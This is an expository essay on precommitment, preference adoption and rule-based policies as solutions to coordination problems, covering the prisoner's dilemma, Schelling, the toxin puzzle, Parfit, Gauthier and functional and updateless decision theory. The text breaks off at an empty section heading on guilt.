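# Precommitment, preference adoption and algorithmic policies as solutions to coordination problems

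## Coordination problems and three ways to change one's later choice

A coordination problem is a situation in which separate choices lead to an outcome that everyone likes less than another available one. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) gave the example of a drainage ditch behind one house that would protect two. The ditch costs $1,000 and is worth $800 to each owner, so neither will dig it alone, but if they split the bill, each comes out $300 ahead. Schelling expected most neighbours to manage this. He was less sure they would find a scoutmaster when the job takes ten hours a week, each neighbour thinks it worth eight hours of his own time, and one man has to do all of it.

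People can change what they will later choose in such situations in three broad ways. In precommitment, they bind themselves beforehand by removing a tempting option or attaching a penalty to it. In preference adoption, they come to hold preferences that differ from those used to judge their success. In what some writers call an algorithmic action, they choose a rule, such as a contract or a computer program, and the rule determines what they do. Which of these helps, and in what form, depends on the structure of the problem. Two small games show most of the differences.

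### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story about two suspects in separate cells, but an exchange of caps has the same structure and easier numbers. In a version from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and each must decide whether to hand over their cap. Suppose each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 2. Each ends up with 2 if they swap and 1 if both keep their caps. Someone who keeps their cap and receives the other has 3, and someone who gives theirs away and gets nothing has 0. Game theorists call giving "cooperating" and keeping "defecting", and they list the payoffs in a table with the row player's number first.

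| Prisoner's dilemma | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Row defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting gives Row more in both cases, so it is her dominant strategy, meaning a choice that is best whatever the others do. The table is symmetric, so the same holds for Column. Both therefore defect and get 1, though both would have preferred the 2 they would get if both cooperated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that each player needs to know only their own payoffs to reason this way, and that it makes no difference how well they understand or trust each other.

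A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, credits John Nash's 1951 paper with proposing it as a general solution for games. We can find the equilibria in a payoff table by checking whether either player would gain by switching from each cell. If both players cooperate, either gains by switching to defection (3 instead of 2). If only one cooperates, that player gains by switching (1 instead of 0). Neither player gains by switching from mutual defection, so it is the game's only equilibrium.

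The assurance game, also known as the stag hunt, looks similar but works quite differently. Two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, and each hunter's half is worth 2. Either hunter can catch a hare worth 1 alone. A hunter who waits for the stag while the other chases a hare gets nothing.

| Assurance game | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
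| Row defects | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here neither player has a dominant strategy. Cooperating is best if the other cooperates (2 against 1), and defecting is best if the other defects (1 against 0). Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are therefore both equilibria. Which one the players reach depends on what they expect each other to do, and this is the problem of equilibrium selection. If Row thinks Column will cooperate with probability *p*, cooperating gives her 2*p* on average and defecting always gives her 1, so she should cooperate when *p* is above one half. (There is a third equilibrium, in which each cooperates with probability exactly one half and expects to get 1.) If Row is certain that Column will cooperate, she has no reason to defect, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma she would still do better by defecting.

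### Schelling's account of precommitment

Schelling's essay is the usual starting point for the theory of binding oneself. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* (1993), Schelling recalls that he came to the idea as a graduate student and then saw it in practice continually during five years on the Marshall Plan and in foreign-aid negotiations. The essay became the second chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Most of it concerns bargaining over how to divide a gain, where more for one side means less for the other. Its central paradox is that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

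His main example is the sale of a house. The house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, and the seller knows this, so the buyer cannot credibly claim that $16,000 is his limit. But he can make it his limit by placing an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him, and he would walk away. The seller can take $16,000 or lose the sale. *Pre-Commitment*, a wiki entry by Chris_Leong on the AI Alignment Forum, gives the general test that game theorists tend to apply, which is that a commitment holds when the penalty for going back on it outweighs the gain. The buyer's bet meets this test because paying more than $16,000 would gain him less than $4,000 and cost him the $5,000 forfeit.

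The device works only under certain conditions. The buyer must commit himself before the seller does. If the seller has already tied himself in the same way to $19,000, the two hold incompatible positions and there is no sale, and the same can happen by accident when they bargain by letter and their commitments cross in the post. (The theory of commitments that conflict has its own section below.)

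The seller must also see and understand the commitment. A buyer who makes the bet but cannot show it to anyone gives up flexibility and gains nothing. Likewise, a union that stakes its reputation on a wage demand needs publicity, because its reputation is at risk only if outsiders learn both what it demanded and what it finally accepted.

Finally, the buyer must be unable to undo what he has done, and Schelling thought contracts were weaker here than they look. The seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet, and threaten otherwise to sell at $16,000, in which case the third party collects nothing. Betting with a large number of people would help, because rounding them all up would be too difficult. A third party whose whole business depended on a reputation for never renegotiating would also help. Schelling found it remarkable that persons and nations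 have no simple, universal way of committing themselves. He concluded that who can commit, and how, depends mostly on institutions, so theory alone cannot settle it.

A promise relaxes the last of these conditions a little. The buyer's bet would be useless if the seller could cancel it, but a promise can still work if the other player is able to release the promiser, because she gains from holding him to it. He only has to be unable to release himself, though even that can be hard to arrange. A kidnapper may want to let his prisoner go, and the prisoner would gladly swear never to inform on him, yet they may find no way to make the oath binding. Corporations can make binding promises because they have what textbooks call the right to be sued. This right benefits them, since nobody would lend a corporation money or sign a contract with it otherwise.

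### Unconditional and conditional commitments

In the assurance game, a plain promise is enough. If Row binds herself to cooperate whatever happens, and Column sees this before he chooses, he gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so he cooperates. Row does not regret her promise, since cooperating is her best reply to his choice.

Making the same promise in the prisoner's dilemma is a mistake. Column can now get 2 by cooperating or 3 by defecting, so Column defects and Row gets 0. Without any commitment, Row would have got 1. Her promise met all of Schelling's conditions, since it was first, visible and irrevocable, but it made her worse off because she could no longer respond to defection.

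Row needs a conditional commitment, a binding promise to act in a given way if others act, or commit themselves to act, in a given way. Suppose she binds herself to cooperate if Column cooperates and to defect if he defects. Column can no longer get 3 by defecting while she cooperates. He now gets 2 if he cooperates and 1 if he defects.

| Row's commitment | Column's options in the assurance game | Column's options in the prisoner's dilemma |
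|---|---|---|
| Cooperate whatever Column does | 2 or 1: he cooperates | 2 or 3: he defects |
| Cooperate only if Column does | 2 or 1: he cooperates | 2 or 1: he cooperates |

The order of events matters. Row commits first but acts last, or at least acts through something that can respond to what Column did. Schelling illustrated promises with a game that has the structure of the prisoner's dilemma, and observed that whichever player moves first, the other has an incentive to cheat. One party must be able to bind himself not to cheat so that the other can safely move first. If they must move simultaneously, both must be able to make enforceable promises.

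In the prisoner's dilemma, Row only needs to commit to rewarding cooperation, because she would answer defection with defection anyway, to get 1 rather than 0. Suppose her payoff from mutual defection falls from 1 to −1 and the other payoffs stay the same. Now, if Column defects, Row would rather cooperate and get 0. Column knows this, so without a commitment he defects and gets 3. To get him to cooperate, Row must commit both to defecting if he defects and to cooperating if he cooperates, although in each case she would rather do the opposite. Schelling describes such a commitment as both a promise and a threat.

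Suppose the players move simultaneously and a court enforces promises to cooperate by fining a player 2 for defecting against someone who cooperated. The only change to the prisoner's dilemma table is that the 3 becomes a 1, which gives exactly the assurance game. The fine removes the temptation to defect against a cooperator, but mutual defection is still an equilibrium, so each player still needs to expect the other to cooperate. A fine of 2 for any defection would make cooperation dominant (2 against 1 if the other player cooperates, 0 against −1 if the other defects). But a player who is the only one to accept that fine has made the unconditional promise that failed above, so a sensible contract takes effect only when both have signed it.

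All of this assumes that someone can observe the act the commitment depends on. A politician who buys a vote in a secret ballot cannot check how the voter voted, and may instead have to make payment depend on winning the election. Where there is no enforcement, Schelling suggested splitting the exchange into small steps. If two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does, each will be tempted to let the other pay first and then keep their own money. If they alternate many small contributions, neither risks more than one instalment, and each has a reason to keep paying. This method relies on the value of future dealings, so it requires no binding commitment.

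### An offer of $10,000

Commenters discussed the relation between precommitment, preference adoption and algorithmic action under Zvi's *Little Echo* (2025), a blog post about a winter solstice gathering. One imagined an offer of $10,000 today for making a good-faith effort to prevent yourself from accepting $100 tomorrow. You would get the most money, $10,100, if you tried sincerely, failed, and took the $100 as well. But you cannot aim at that result, because an effort designed to fail is not made in good faith.

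The commenter thought the payer was buying a change of preferences. For a day you are to want something that conflicts with what you will want the day after, so what is rational by one set of preferences will be irrational by the other. On this view, coordination problems reward people for the same change. The comparison fits the prisoner's dilemma when Column moves first. He cooperates only if he expects Row to reciprocate, so she gets his cooperation by being disposed to reciprocate. Once he has cooperated, she gets 3 by defecting and 2 by reciprocating. The comparison fits less well in that the payer rewards an honest attempt even if it fails, whereas Column loses 2 if Row's attempt fails.

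Another participant replied that nobody needs to change their preferences to do this. A person can enact a policy, which may be external to them. They choose to follow an algorithm that determines what they do, instead of choosing to cooperate, and that choice is the "algorithmic action". Ordinary contracts work this way, as do assurance contracts, which are pledges that bind only if enough others make them.

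Someone who precommits to refusing the $100 might deposit $200 with a friend, which they forfeit if they accept the $100. Someone who adopts a preference comes to find taking the money distasteful, and turns it down tomorrow without feeling constrained. Someone who enacts a policy instructs the bank to return the payment, and may still want the $100. The categories overlap, since an instruction that the bank will not let its customer cancel is also a precommitment. But precommitment concerns whether one can go back, preference adoption concerns what one wants, and algorithmic action concerns choosing a rule instead of an individual act.

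Adopting a preference can alter a game in the same way as a fine. If Row would feel guilt equivalent to a loss of 2 when she defects against a cooperator, she values the 3 in the table at 1, which puts her in the assurance game. Her material payoff, which is measured on the original scale regardless of the preferences she adopts, is still 3. Column can read a contract that imposes a fine, but he has to infer Row's guilt from her conduct. The transparency of a situation is how much a player can find out about another's preferences, policy or code before acting, and results throughout the subject depend on it.

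The second commenter also remarked that there are more algorithmic actions than plain ones. In the games above, each player has two acts. A rule that takes the other player's act as input must specify a response to each, so there are four possible rules: always cooperate, always defect, copy the other player, and do the opposite. Copying is the conditional commitment that solved the prisoner's dilemma. The idea of players choosing rules is not new. Myerson notes that von Neumann, in 1928, already reduced games with many moves to a single stage in which the players simultaneously choose strategies, each a complete plan for every position that might arise. Such strategies remain private and open to revision, whereas contracts and published programs can be binding and visible. Some programs can also take one another's code as input, a possibility that theorems discussed later make precise.

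The commenters also disagreed about whether someone whose attempt at self-restraint has failed should take the $100 on the second day. The next section covers the philosophical arguments on this question.

### Kinds of evidence

Different kinds of research on these questions support different kinds of conclusion. Philosophers consider what a rational person ought to do, usually using invented cases like the $10,000 offer. Their arguments can expose an inconsistency or show that two principles require different choices, but they cannot establish how often people follow either principle.

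Formal models and theorems establish what follows from stated assumptions about players, payoffs and information. If the proof is sound, the conclusion is certain, but only for players who match the assumptions. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling assumed that players calculate consciously and consistently because this helped him build theory, and he acknowledged that the results might be either a good approximation of real behaviour or a caricature of it.

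Experiments test how well the theory fits people's behavior. In the first, early in 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma one hundred times in a row, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The players did not settle into constant defection. Nash, commenting on a draft of the report, replied that this did not show that defection is irrational in a game played once, because a hundred linked rounds make a different game. An experiment measures what its participants did under its rules and stakes, so applying the result to other rules requires further argument.

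Experiments with software, from tournaments between hand-written programs to trials of language models as players, are easier to repeat and vary than experiments with people, and the experimenter can often inspect the code. Their results are specific to the programs and payoffs tested, and they don't show what motivates people unless someone has compared the software with human players.

Real-world commitments, such as treaties and crowdfunding campaigns, have real stakes and run for years. But people choose to enter them, and there is seldom a record of what they would have done otherwise. Their motives are also hard to judge. Schelling warned that an observer can rarely tell with confidence whether union leaders who stir up their members before a wage negotiation are deliberately making it harder for themselves to compromise or are simply angry.

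## Philosophical arguments on whether to keep a commitment

Someone who already has the $10,000, and whose attempt at self-restraint has failed, gains nothing by refusing the $100. People who have made promises or threats are often in the same position. They have already benefited from being committed, and doing what they committed to do would now only make them worse off. Philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to carry out the commitment anyway. Much of their argument concerns two hypothetical cases from the early 1980s.

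### The toxin puzzle and the hitchhiker

The philosopher Gregory Kavka published the toxin puzzle in the journal *Analysis* in January 1983, and *Kavka's toxin puzzle* (Somers, 2010) quotes it at length. A billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. You do not have to drink it to be paid. If you form the intention, the money will be in your account hours before it is time to drink.

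Most people would happily drink the toxin for a million dollars, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) explains, the money is paid for intending to drink it, not for drinking it. By the afternoon you either have the money or you don't, so drinking would only make you ill for a day. You can work this out at midnight too, so you expect not to drink, and it is hard to intend something you are confident you won't do. A side bet that cost you two million dollars if you didn't drink would solve the problem, because you would then have a good reason to drink. Kavka rules out such incentives, as well as hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention.

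In the toxin puzzle, the best outcome is to intend to drink the toxin and then not drink it. But someone who plans not to drink does not intend to drink, so no plan can produce this outcome. *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle* (Wapner, 2024) builds a mathematical model to find the optimal course of action and concludes that the model's optimal action is irrational, which makes the model useless to a rational player.

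The second case comes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man's car breaks down in the desert at midnight. He stops the only other driver, a stranger, and promises her a large reward if she takes him home, where his money is. He cannot lie convincingly, and he never does what he believes will be worse for himself. Once he is home, paying would be worse for him, so he knows he would not pay. She can tell he is lying and leaves him in the desert for the night.

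Parfit considers the objection that the man could get home by deciding to keep his promise. He replies that people cannot decide to do what they know they will not do. The case has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma in which the driver moves first.

Later writers changed the case so that the traveller will die without a lift, and set the price at $1,000. *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, a web article on this version, notes that the problem arises even if the driver cannot read faces perfectly. If the traveller values his life at $1,000,000, being the sort of person who pays is worthwhile even if it raises his chance of rescue by only a tenth of a percentage point.

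### Parfit on rational irrationality

Parfit used the hitchhiker case to examine what he called the Self-interest Theory. According to this theory, each person's supremely rational aim is that his own life go as well as possible, and it is irrational to do what one believes will be worse for oneself. A traveller who is never irrational in this sense does worse than a trustworthy one, which looks like an objection to the theory.

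Parfit thought it was not. The theory applies to dispositions as well as acts, and it implies that the traveller should make himself trustworthy if he can. If he does and gets home, the theory still implies that paying the driver is irrational. Parfit accepted both conclusions and called such cases "rational irrationality".

Parfit argued that it can be rational to cause oneself to act irrationally, and that an act does not become rational just because it comes from a motive one had good reason to acquire. In his example, a robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe. Opening it is also dangerous, because the robber may then kill the whole family to stop them reporting his car. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and tells the robber that he loves his children, so please kill them. Threats no longer affect him, so the robber's best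 option is to leave. The man was rational to take the drug, even though he acts irrationally under its influence.

A person can also act irrationally in this sense without a drug. Parfit describes a writer, Kate, whose strongest desire is that her books be as good as possible. She often works until she collapses from exhaustion and becomes depressed, and she believes she would be happier if she worked a little less. But she would work less only if she cared less about her books, and then her work would bore her. Kate can therefore say that her overwork is irrational while denying that she is an irrational person.

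### Gauthier's argument for constrained maximization

The philosopher David Gauthier reached a different conclusion in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* summarises the argument in two steps. First, it is rational to acquire a disposition to behave morally towards people who share it, because having it brings the highest utility one can attain in practice. Second, once one has the disposition, it is rational to act on it. If both steps hold, people have a reason to keep moral constraints simply because doing so is part of efficiently pursuing whatever they want.

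Gauthier compared two types of person. A straightforward maximizer does whatever is best for herself in each choice, so she always defects in a prisoner's dilemma. A constrained maximizer cooperates with people she expects to cooperate and defects against everyone else. This rule is circular when two constrained maximizers meet, because each one's choice depends on the other's. Peter Danielson tackled this problem with programs described in a later section. Gauthier assumed that people are translucent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing, but not with certainty.

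We can work out which type does better by first dividing the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma by 3, so that defecting alone is worth 1, mutual cooperation 2/3, mutual defection 1/3, and cooperating alone 0. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximizers in the population, *p* the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and *q* the chance that a straightforward maximizer exploits a constrained one. In all other meetings, both players defect.

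| | Meets a constrained maximizer (chance *r*) | Meets a straightforward maximizer (chance 1 − *r*) |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained maximizer gets | 2/3 with chance *p*, otherwise 1/3 | 0 with chance *q*, otherwise 1/3 |
| Straightforward maximizer gets | 1 with chance *q*, otherwise 1/3 | 1/3 |

Everyone starts from a baseline of 1/3, the payoff from mutual defection, to which we add expected gains and subtract expected losses. A constrained maximizer gains 1/3 with probability *rp*, when she and another recognise each other, and loses 1/3 with probability (1 − *r*)*q*, when someone exploits her. A straightforward maximizer gains 2/3 with probability *rq*, when she exploits someone.

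Constrained maximizer: 1/3 + [*rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*]/3

Straightforward maximizer: 1/3 + 2*rq*/3

The first is larger when *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q* is greater than 2*rq*. Adding (1 − *r*)*q* to both sides gives *rp* > (1 + *r*)*q*, and dividing by *rq* gives the condition:

*p*/*q* > (*r* + 1)/*r*

If half the population are constrained maximizers, *p* must be more than three times *q* for them to do better than straightforward maximizers. With *p* at 0.8 and *q* at 0.2, constrained maximizers average about 0.43 and straightforward maximizers 0.40. If *q* rises to 0.3, the averages become about 0.42 and 0.43. The required ratio of *p* to *q* rises to 5 when a quarter of the population are constrained maximizers and to 11 when a tenth are. It never falls below 2, so constrained maximizers cannot do better in any population unless people recognise cooperators more than twice as often as they fall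 victim to defectors. The section on laboratory experiments discusses whether people can do this.

The model leaves out cases where one constrained maximizer recognises another but is not recognised in return, and so cooperates while the other defects. *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (Franssen 1994) improved the argument by allowing for this accidental exploitation. Such accidents do little damage with the payoffs used here, because the exploited player's 0 and the other player's 1 average 1/2, which is more than the 1/3 each would get from mutual defection.

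Franssen's other, more serious criticism is that Gauthier's reasoning may apply only to a single person joining a population that follows simple rules, and not to rational people who are all choosing their dispositions. The formula treats *r* as fixed, but if everyone is choosing, *r* depends on their choices. In a population of straightforward maximizers, the first person to become constrained has nobody to cooperate with and sometimes gets exploited. If everyone else is constrained and *p* is more than twice *q*, a person does better by being constrained too. The choice of disposition is therefore an assurance game, with one equilibrium in which everyone is constrained and another in which nobody is.

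It might be better still to seem trustworthy while remaining self-interested. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, reports that Gauthier first answered that people are too translucent to get away with this. Gauthier later gave up that claim and suggested that being able to promise sincerely brings benefits that outweigh its drawbacks. Parfit could not see what those benefits would be for someone who could get away with insincerity, and thought the argument still needed the assumption that people are translucent.

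### From a useful disposition to a rational act

Even if the calculation is right, it only supports the first step, that having the disposition is beneficial. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (2010) says that the part of Gauthier's programme that has met with most scepticism is the idea of adopting a disposition that will constrain one's later choices, and that Gauthier never specified how people would do this. Holly Smith, in *Deriving Morality from Rationality* (1991), objected to the second step, arguing that even when the effects of forming an intention make it worth forming, this does not show that carrying it out is rational when the time comes.

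Gauthier argued that an act is rational if it results from a disposition that is in the agent's interests, even if the act itself makes the agent worse off. Parfit tested this view with threats, because a disposition to ignore threats can benefit someone just as a disposition to keep promises can.

In one thought experiment, two people on a desert island cannot deceive each other. One has a bomb and has become someone who always carries out his threats, which lets him enslave the other. The second man escapes by becoming someone who always ignores threats, which makes threatening him pointless. The first man later forgets this and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. The second man knows the threat is real, but on Gauthier's view it is rational for him to keep the coconut and die, because he had good reason to become someone who ignores threats.

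Gauthier at first accepted this conclusion, writing "We are unmoved". He later revised his view so that nobody has to keep acting on a disposition after learning that it has made his life go worse. Parfit replied with a version of the story in which ignoring threats saved the man's life some time ago, and a rescue party has just landed on the beach. Acquiring the disposition has still made his life go better on the whole, so the revised view implies that he should refuse the coconut and be killed just before he would have been rescued.

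Gauthier could avoid this by saying that it is rational to act on a disposition only while having it is in one's interests. Parfit thought Gauthier seemed to accept this version when discussing the robbery. But Gauthier would then have to give up the conclusion he wanted about promises. Being trustworthy benefits people while they are negotiating an agreement, but it may no longer benefit them when the time comes to keep it. The traveller who has reached home would do best to lose his trustworthiness just long enough to avoid paying.

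| When is it rational to act on a disposition? | Refusing the coconut | Paying the driver |
|---|---|---|
| If one acquired it because one reasonably believed it would make one's life go better | Rational | Rational |
| If one can still reasonably believe that acquiring it did so | Rational if it brought larger benefits earlier | Rational |
| If one can reasonably believe that having it now does so | Irrational | Irrational, unless some further agreement depends on it |

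Gauthier developed another argument in connection with nuclear deterrence. It may be rational to form an intention to retaliate, since the intention may prevent an attack. If so, he argued, it must also be rational to retaliate if deterrence fails, because one cannot accept a policy and reject the actions it requires. The philosopher David Lewis agreed about the intention but denied that retaliating would be rational. Parfit sided with Lewis, arguing that the intention is what protects a country and that retaliation would be an unwelcome side effect of having it.

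Gauthier also argued that people would do better if they accepted his theory of rationality instead of the Self-interest Theory. Parfit cites Shelly Kagan's objection to an early form of this argument, which started from the Self-interest Theory. The two theories are incompatible, so if the Self-interest Theory is true, Gauthier's is false. If the Self-interest Theory is false, it makes no difference which beliefs it favours. More generally, a belief can be useful without being true, and Gauthier imagined a demon who rewards people for holding false beliefs about rationality.

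I think these objections defeat the general principle that useful dispositions make the resulting acts rational.

They leave open whether there are other grounds for keeping promises, as Parfit said. Paying a stranger who has rescued you seems far more sensible than dying over a coconut, so a narrower principle about promises might be defensible even though Gauthier's is not.

### Resolute choice and precommitment devices

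If an act is rational only when it is best at the time, people who want to keep to a plan have to change what will be best at the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who always means to save for retirement but spends the money every payday. She could join a workplace scheme that automatically deposits part of her pay, charges a large penalty for withdrawals and requires a month's notice to leave. Spending the money would then cost her more than it is worth to her.

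In *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, Andreou discusses the suspicion that people who complain about their lack of self-control but never use a precommitment device do not really care about their goal. She replies that a suitable device may be hard to identify or obtain, and that people who procrastinate can also put off setting one up.

Other philosophers think that rational people often need no device. A resolute person adopts a plan and sticks to it, even if another act would suit her preferences as well or better when the time comes. *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (McClennen, 2009) examines this idea alongside Gauthier's view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gauthier and McClennen both hold that being rational means deliberating in the way that best serves one's concerns. Someone who sticks to a well-chosen plan can win Kavka's million,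 unlike someone who always picks the act that is best at the time. They conclude that if you did well to plan to drink the toxin, rationality requires you to drink it.

The philosopher Michael Bratman defends a more limited kind of resoluteness. He argues that planners should consider how they will view their choices when the plan is finished, and should usually avoid changes they will regret. This gives the woman saving for retirement a reason to keep saving, because she will regret it if she spends the money every payday. It gives no such reason to drink the toxin, because someone who already has the million will not regret pouring the toxin away. The encyclopedia reports wide agreement that a rational person resists gradual temptations, but not about whether it is rational to drink the toxin.

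Andreou points out that if rational resoluteness is possible, paying to penalise or remove one's other options may be "needlessly roundabout", and only irrationally irresolute people would need to do it. She also questions the contrast between judging acts and judging ways of deliberating. Either can be judged as a whole or moment by moment, and she argues that the verdicts conflict only if we judge the two in different ways. In the toxin puzzle, intending to drink and then drinking is better, judged as a whole, than doing neither. Judged moment by moment, it is a mistake in the afternoon to drink, and also to continue deliberating in a way that leads to drinking.

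Resoluteness is also limited in dealings between people because, like guilt, it is usually hard for another player to see. Kavka's example sets this difficulty aside by stipulating that the billionaire can tell what you intend. A resolute person may still need a commitment device to convince others, even if she doesn't need one to control herself.

### Identical reasoners and the choice of a policy

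The philosophers discussed so far mostly ask whether an earlier plan or disposition gives someone a reason to act later. Another approach is to follow whichever policy would have been best overall, whether or not anyone committed to it beforehand. Its supporters contrast it with causal decision theory, which ranks acts by what they would cause, given what the agent knows at the time. In *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, the causal decision theorist dies in the desert because he knows how he will reason once he is safe.

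Douglas Hofstadter gave an early argument of this kind in his *Scientific American* columns in 1983, for two players who reason identically. If both are sure to reach the same answer, the only possible outcomes of the prisoner's dilemma are mutual cooperation, worth 2 to each, and mutual defection, worth 1. Each should therefore cooperate. Hofstadter called this superrationality. It requires each player to know that the other reasons the same way, but it doesn't require a promise or a way of punishing a defector.

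The argument weakens as the players become less alike. Suppose Row treats her own choice as evidence about Column's, and thinks he will match it with probability *m*. Cooperating gives her 2*m* on average, and defecting gives her *m* + 3(1 − *m*), or 3 − 2*m*, so she should cooperate only if *m* is above three quarters. A causal decision theorist rejects this calculation because Row's choice has no effect on Column's, even if he is her exact copy, and she gets 1 more by defecting whatever he does.

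Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares presented in 2017, gives a reason to ignore that objection. They treat a decision as the output of a mathematical function that more than one thing may compute. Two identical reasoners compute the same function, so neither can suppose that her output changes while the other's stays the same. The same applies to a reasoner and anyone who predicts her decision by working through her reasoning. Parfit regarded payment as a side effect of the disposition that got the traveller home, but for Yudkowsky and Soares, if the driver predicts accurately, a traveller whose reasoning leads him not to pay does not get home.

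In Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, from 2009, an agent explicitly chooses a policy, which specifies an act for every observation she might make. For each policy, she multiplies the value of its result in each possible world by the probability she gave that world before observing anything, and adds up the products. She follows the policy with the highest total, even after she has learned which world she is in.

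In the hitchhiker problem, suppose life is worth $1,000,000, the ride costs $1,000, and the driver predicts correctly with probability *a* whether the traveller will pay. She rescues him only if she expects him to pay. A policy of paying is then worth *a* × $999,000. A policy of not paying is worth (1 − *a*) × $1,000,000, because the traveller survives only if the driver wrongly expects him to pay. Paying is the better policy if *a* is above about 0.5003. The updateless traveller therefore pays when he reaches the city, although he signed nothing and the driver can no longer leave him behind.

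Under this approach, whether you should take the $100 depends on what the $10,000 was for. Suppose the payer can predict whether you would take the $100 after a failed attempt at self-restraint, and pays only people who would not. A policy of refusing is then worth $10,000 and a policy of taking it is worth $100, so you should refuse on the second day, even with no penalty in place. If the payer rewards any honest attempt, the best policy is to try honestly and take the $100 if the attempt fails. The first case is odd, though, because for someone who reliably follows the best policy, adopting the policy of refusing is already an effective attempt, so she should seldom find that it has failed.

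### The causal reply and advice about commitment

A causal decision theorist will answer that on the second day the $10,000 is in the bank whatever you do, so taking the $100 leaves you $100 richer. He can admit that people disposed to refuse the $100 tend to end up with more money, but he thinks this is because the payer rewards a disposition to act irrationally, much as the robber's behaviour rewards insanity. He can also agree that you should have bound yourself on the first day if you could, but not that you should act as if you had.

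William MacAskill pressed the objection with a case he called Bomb. You must take one of two boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb there because she predicted that you would take the right box. If she had predicted that you would take the left box, she would have put no bomb in it. As a policy, taking the left box saves $100 almost every time and kills you once in a trillion trillion cases, so it is better unless you value your life at more than $10²⁶. Functional decision theory therefore implies that you should take the left box, even though you can see the bomb. Parfit raised the same difficulty for Gauthier with the coconut case, in which the policy was also a good one but following it now is fatal and helps nobody.

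One proposed solution is to read functional and updateless decision theory as advice about commitment. On this reading, causal decision theory is an account of which act is rational now, and the other two are accounts of what it would have been best to bind oneself to do. Someone could resolve today to act in future as she would have wanted to commit herself to act. She could then pay the driver in the hitchhiker case without believing that paying is rational in itself, which is close to Parfit's own position. This reading avoids the conclusion that it is rational to burn to death, but it assumes that people can bind themselves by making a resolution. Whether anyone could keep such a resolution in front of a visible bomb is a psychological question.

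The reading also does not capture everything that updateless decision theory implies. A commitment made today can influence only predictions made afterwards. If the driver judged the traveller from a recording made last year, nothing he resolves in the desert will change her judgement, so a causal decision theorist sees no benefit in committing to pay. An updateless traveller would pay anyway, because paying was part of the best policy before the recording was made.

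## Models of adopting preferences that differ from one's interests

A traveller who has come to care about repaying people who rescue him will, once home, want to pay the driver more than he wants to keep the money. He does not have to act against his preferences or follow a policy he would once have chosen. Paying still leaves him $1,000 poorer, so models of preference adoption include both each person's material payoff and the preferences by which she chooses.

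### Sen's as-if preferences

The economist Amartya Sen, in *Choice, Ordering and Morality* (1974), considered what would happen if people in a prisoner's dilemma ranked its four outcomes differently. *Co-operative Solutions to the Prisoner's Dilemma* (MacIntosh, 1991) describes the two moral rankings that Sen proposed.

| Preferences | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | I defect alone | Both cooperate | Both defect | I cooperate alone |
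| Assurance game | Both cooperate | I defect alone | Both defect | I cooperate alone |
| Other-regarding | Both cooperate | I cooperate alone | I defect alone | Both defect |

Two people with other-regarding preferences both cooperate, because each prefers to cooperate whatever the other does. Two people with assurance-game preferences cooperate if each is confident that the other will. Sen pointed out that people need not have these preferences to cooperate. If both act as if they had them, each gets the second-best outcome by his real preferences, rather than the third-best outcome he would get if both acted on their real preferences. Sen concluded that people should encourage each other to have such preferences, or to act as if they had them.

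MacIntosh replied that this gives no individual a reason to change her preferences on her own. If she adopts other-regarding preferences and meets an ordinary defector, she gets 0, when her old preferences would have got her 1. If she only acts as if she had them, she still wants what she wanted before, so once the other player has chosen to cooperate, she does better by defecting. MacIntosh finds the same difficulty in Gauthier's argument. Assurance-game preferences are more useful when acts are public, because either player can then get the other to cooperate by cooperating first. When both choose in secret, each wants to cooperate only if the other does, and knowing this gives neither a reason to cooperate.

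MacIntosh's own solution is to replace the old preferences with a more complicated set. The strongest new preference is to defect against anyone who will probably defect, and against anyone who cooperates or defects unconditionally. The second is for mutual cooperation, and the third is for cooperating with people who share the first two. Because the third preference depends on the other person's preferences rather than their actions, two people who have it can cooperate in secret without each waiting for the other. The old preferences give a player reason to adopt the new ones, which then give the player reason to cooperate. However, the solution assumes that the players know each other's preferences.

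The idea of acting as if one had a preference also assumes that a person can choose in a certain way without wanting to. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change* (2023), report that many economists use "preference" as shorthand for behaviour. On that view, someone who always acts as if she preferred mutual cooperation does prefer it. Strohmaier and Messerli instead treat preferences as mental states that cause choices, which allows for a person to act on a ranking she does not hold.

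### Guilt and other emotions as commitments

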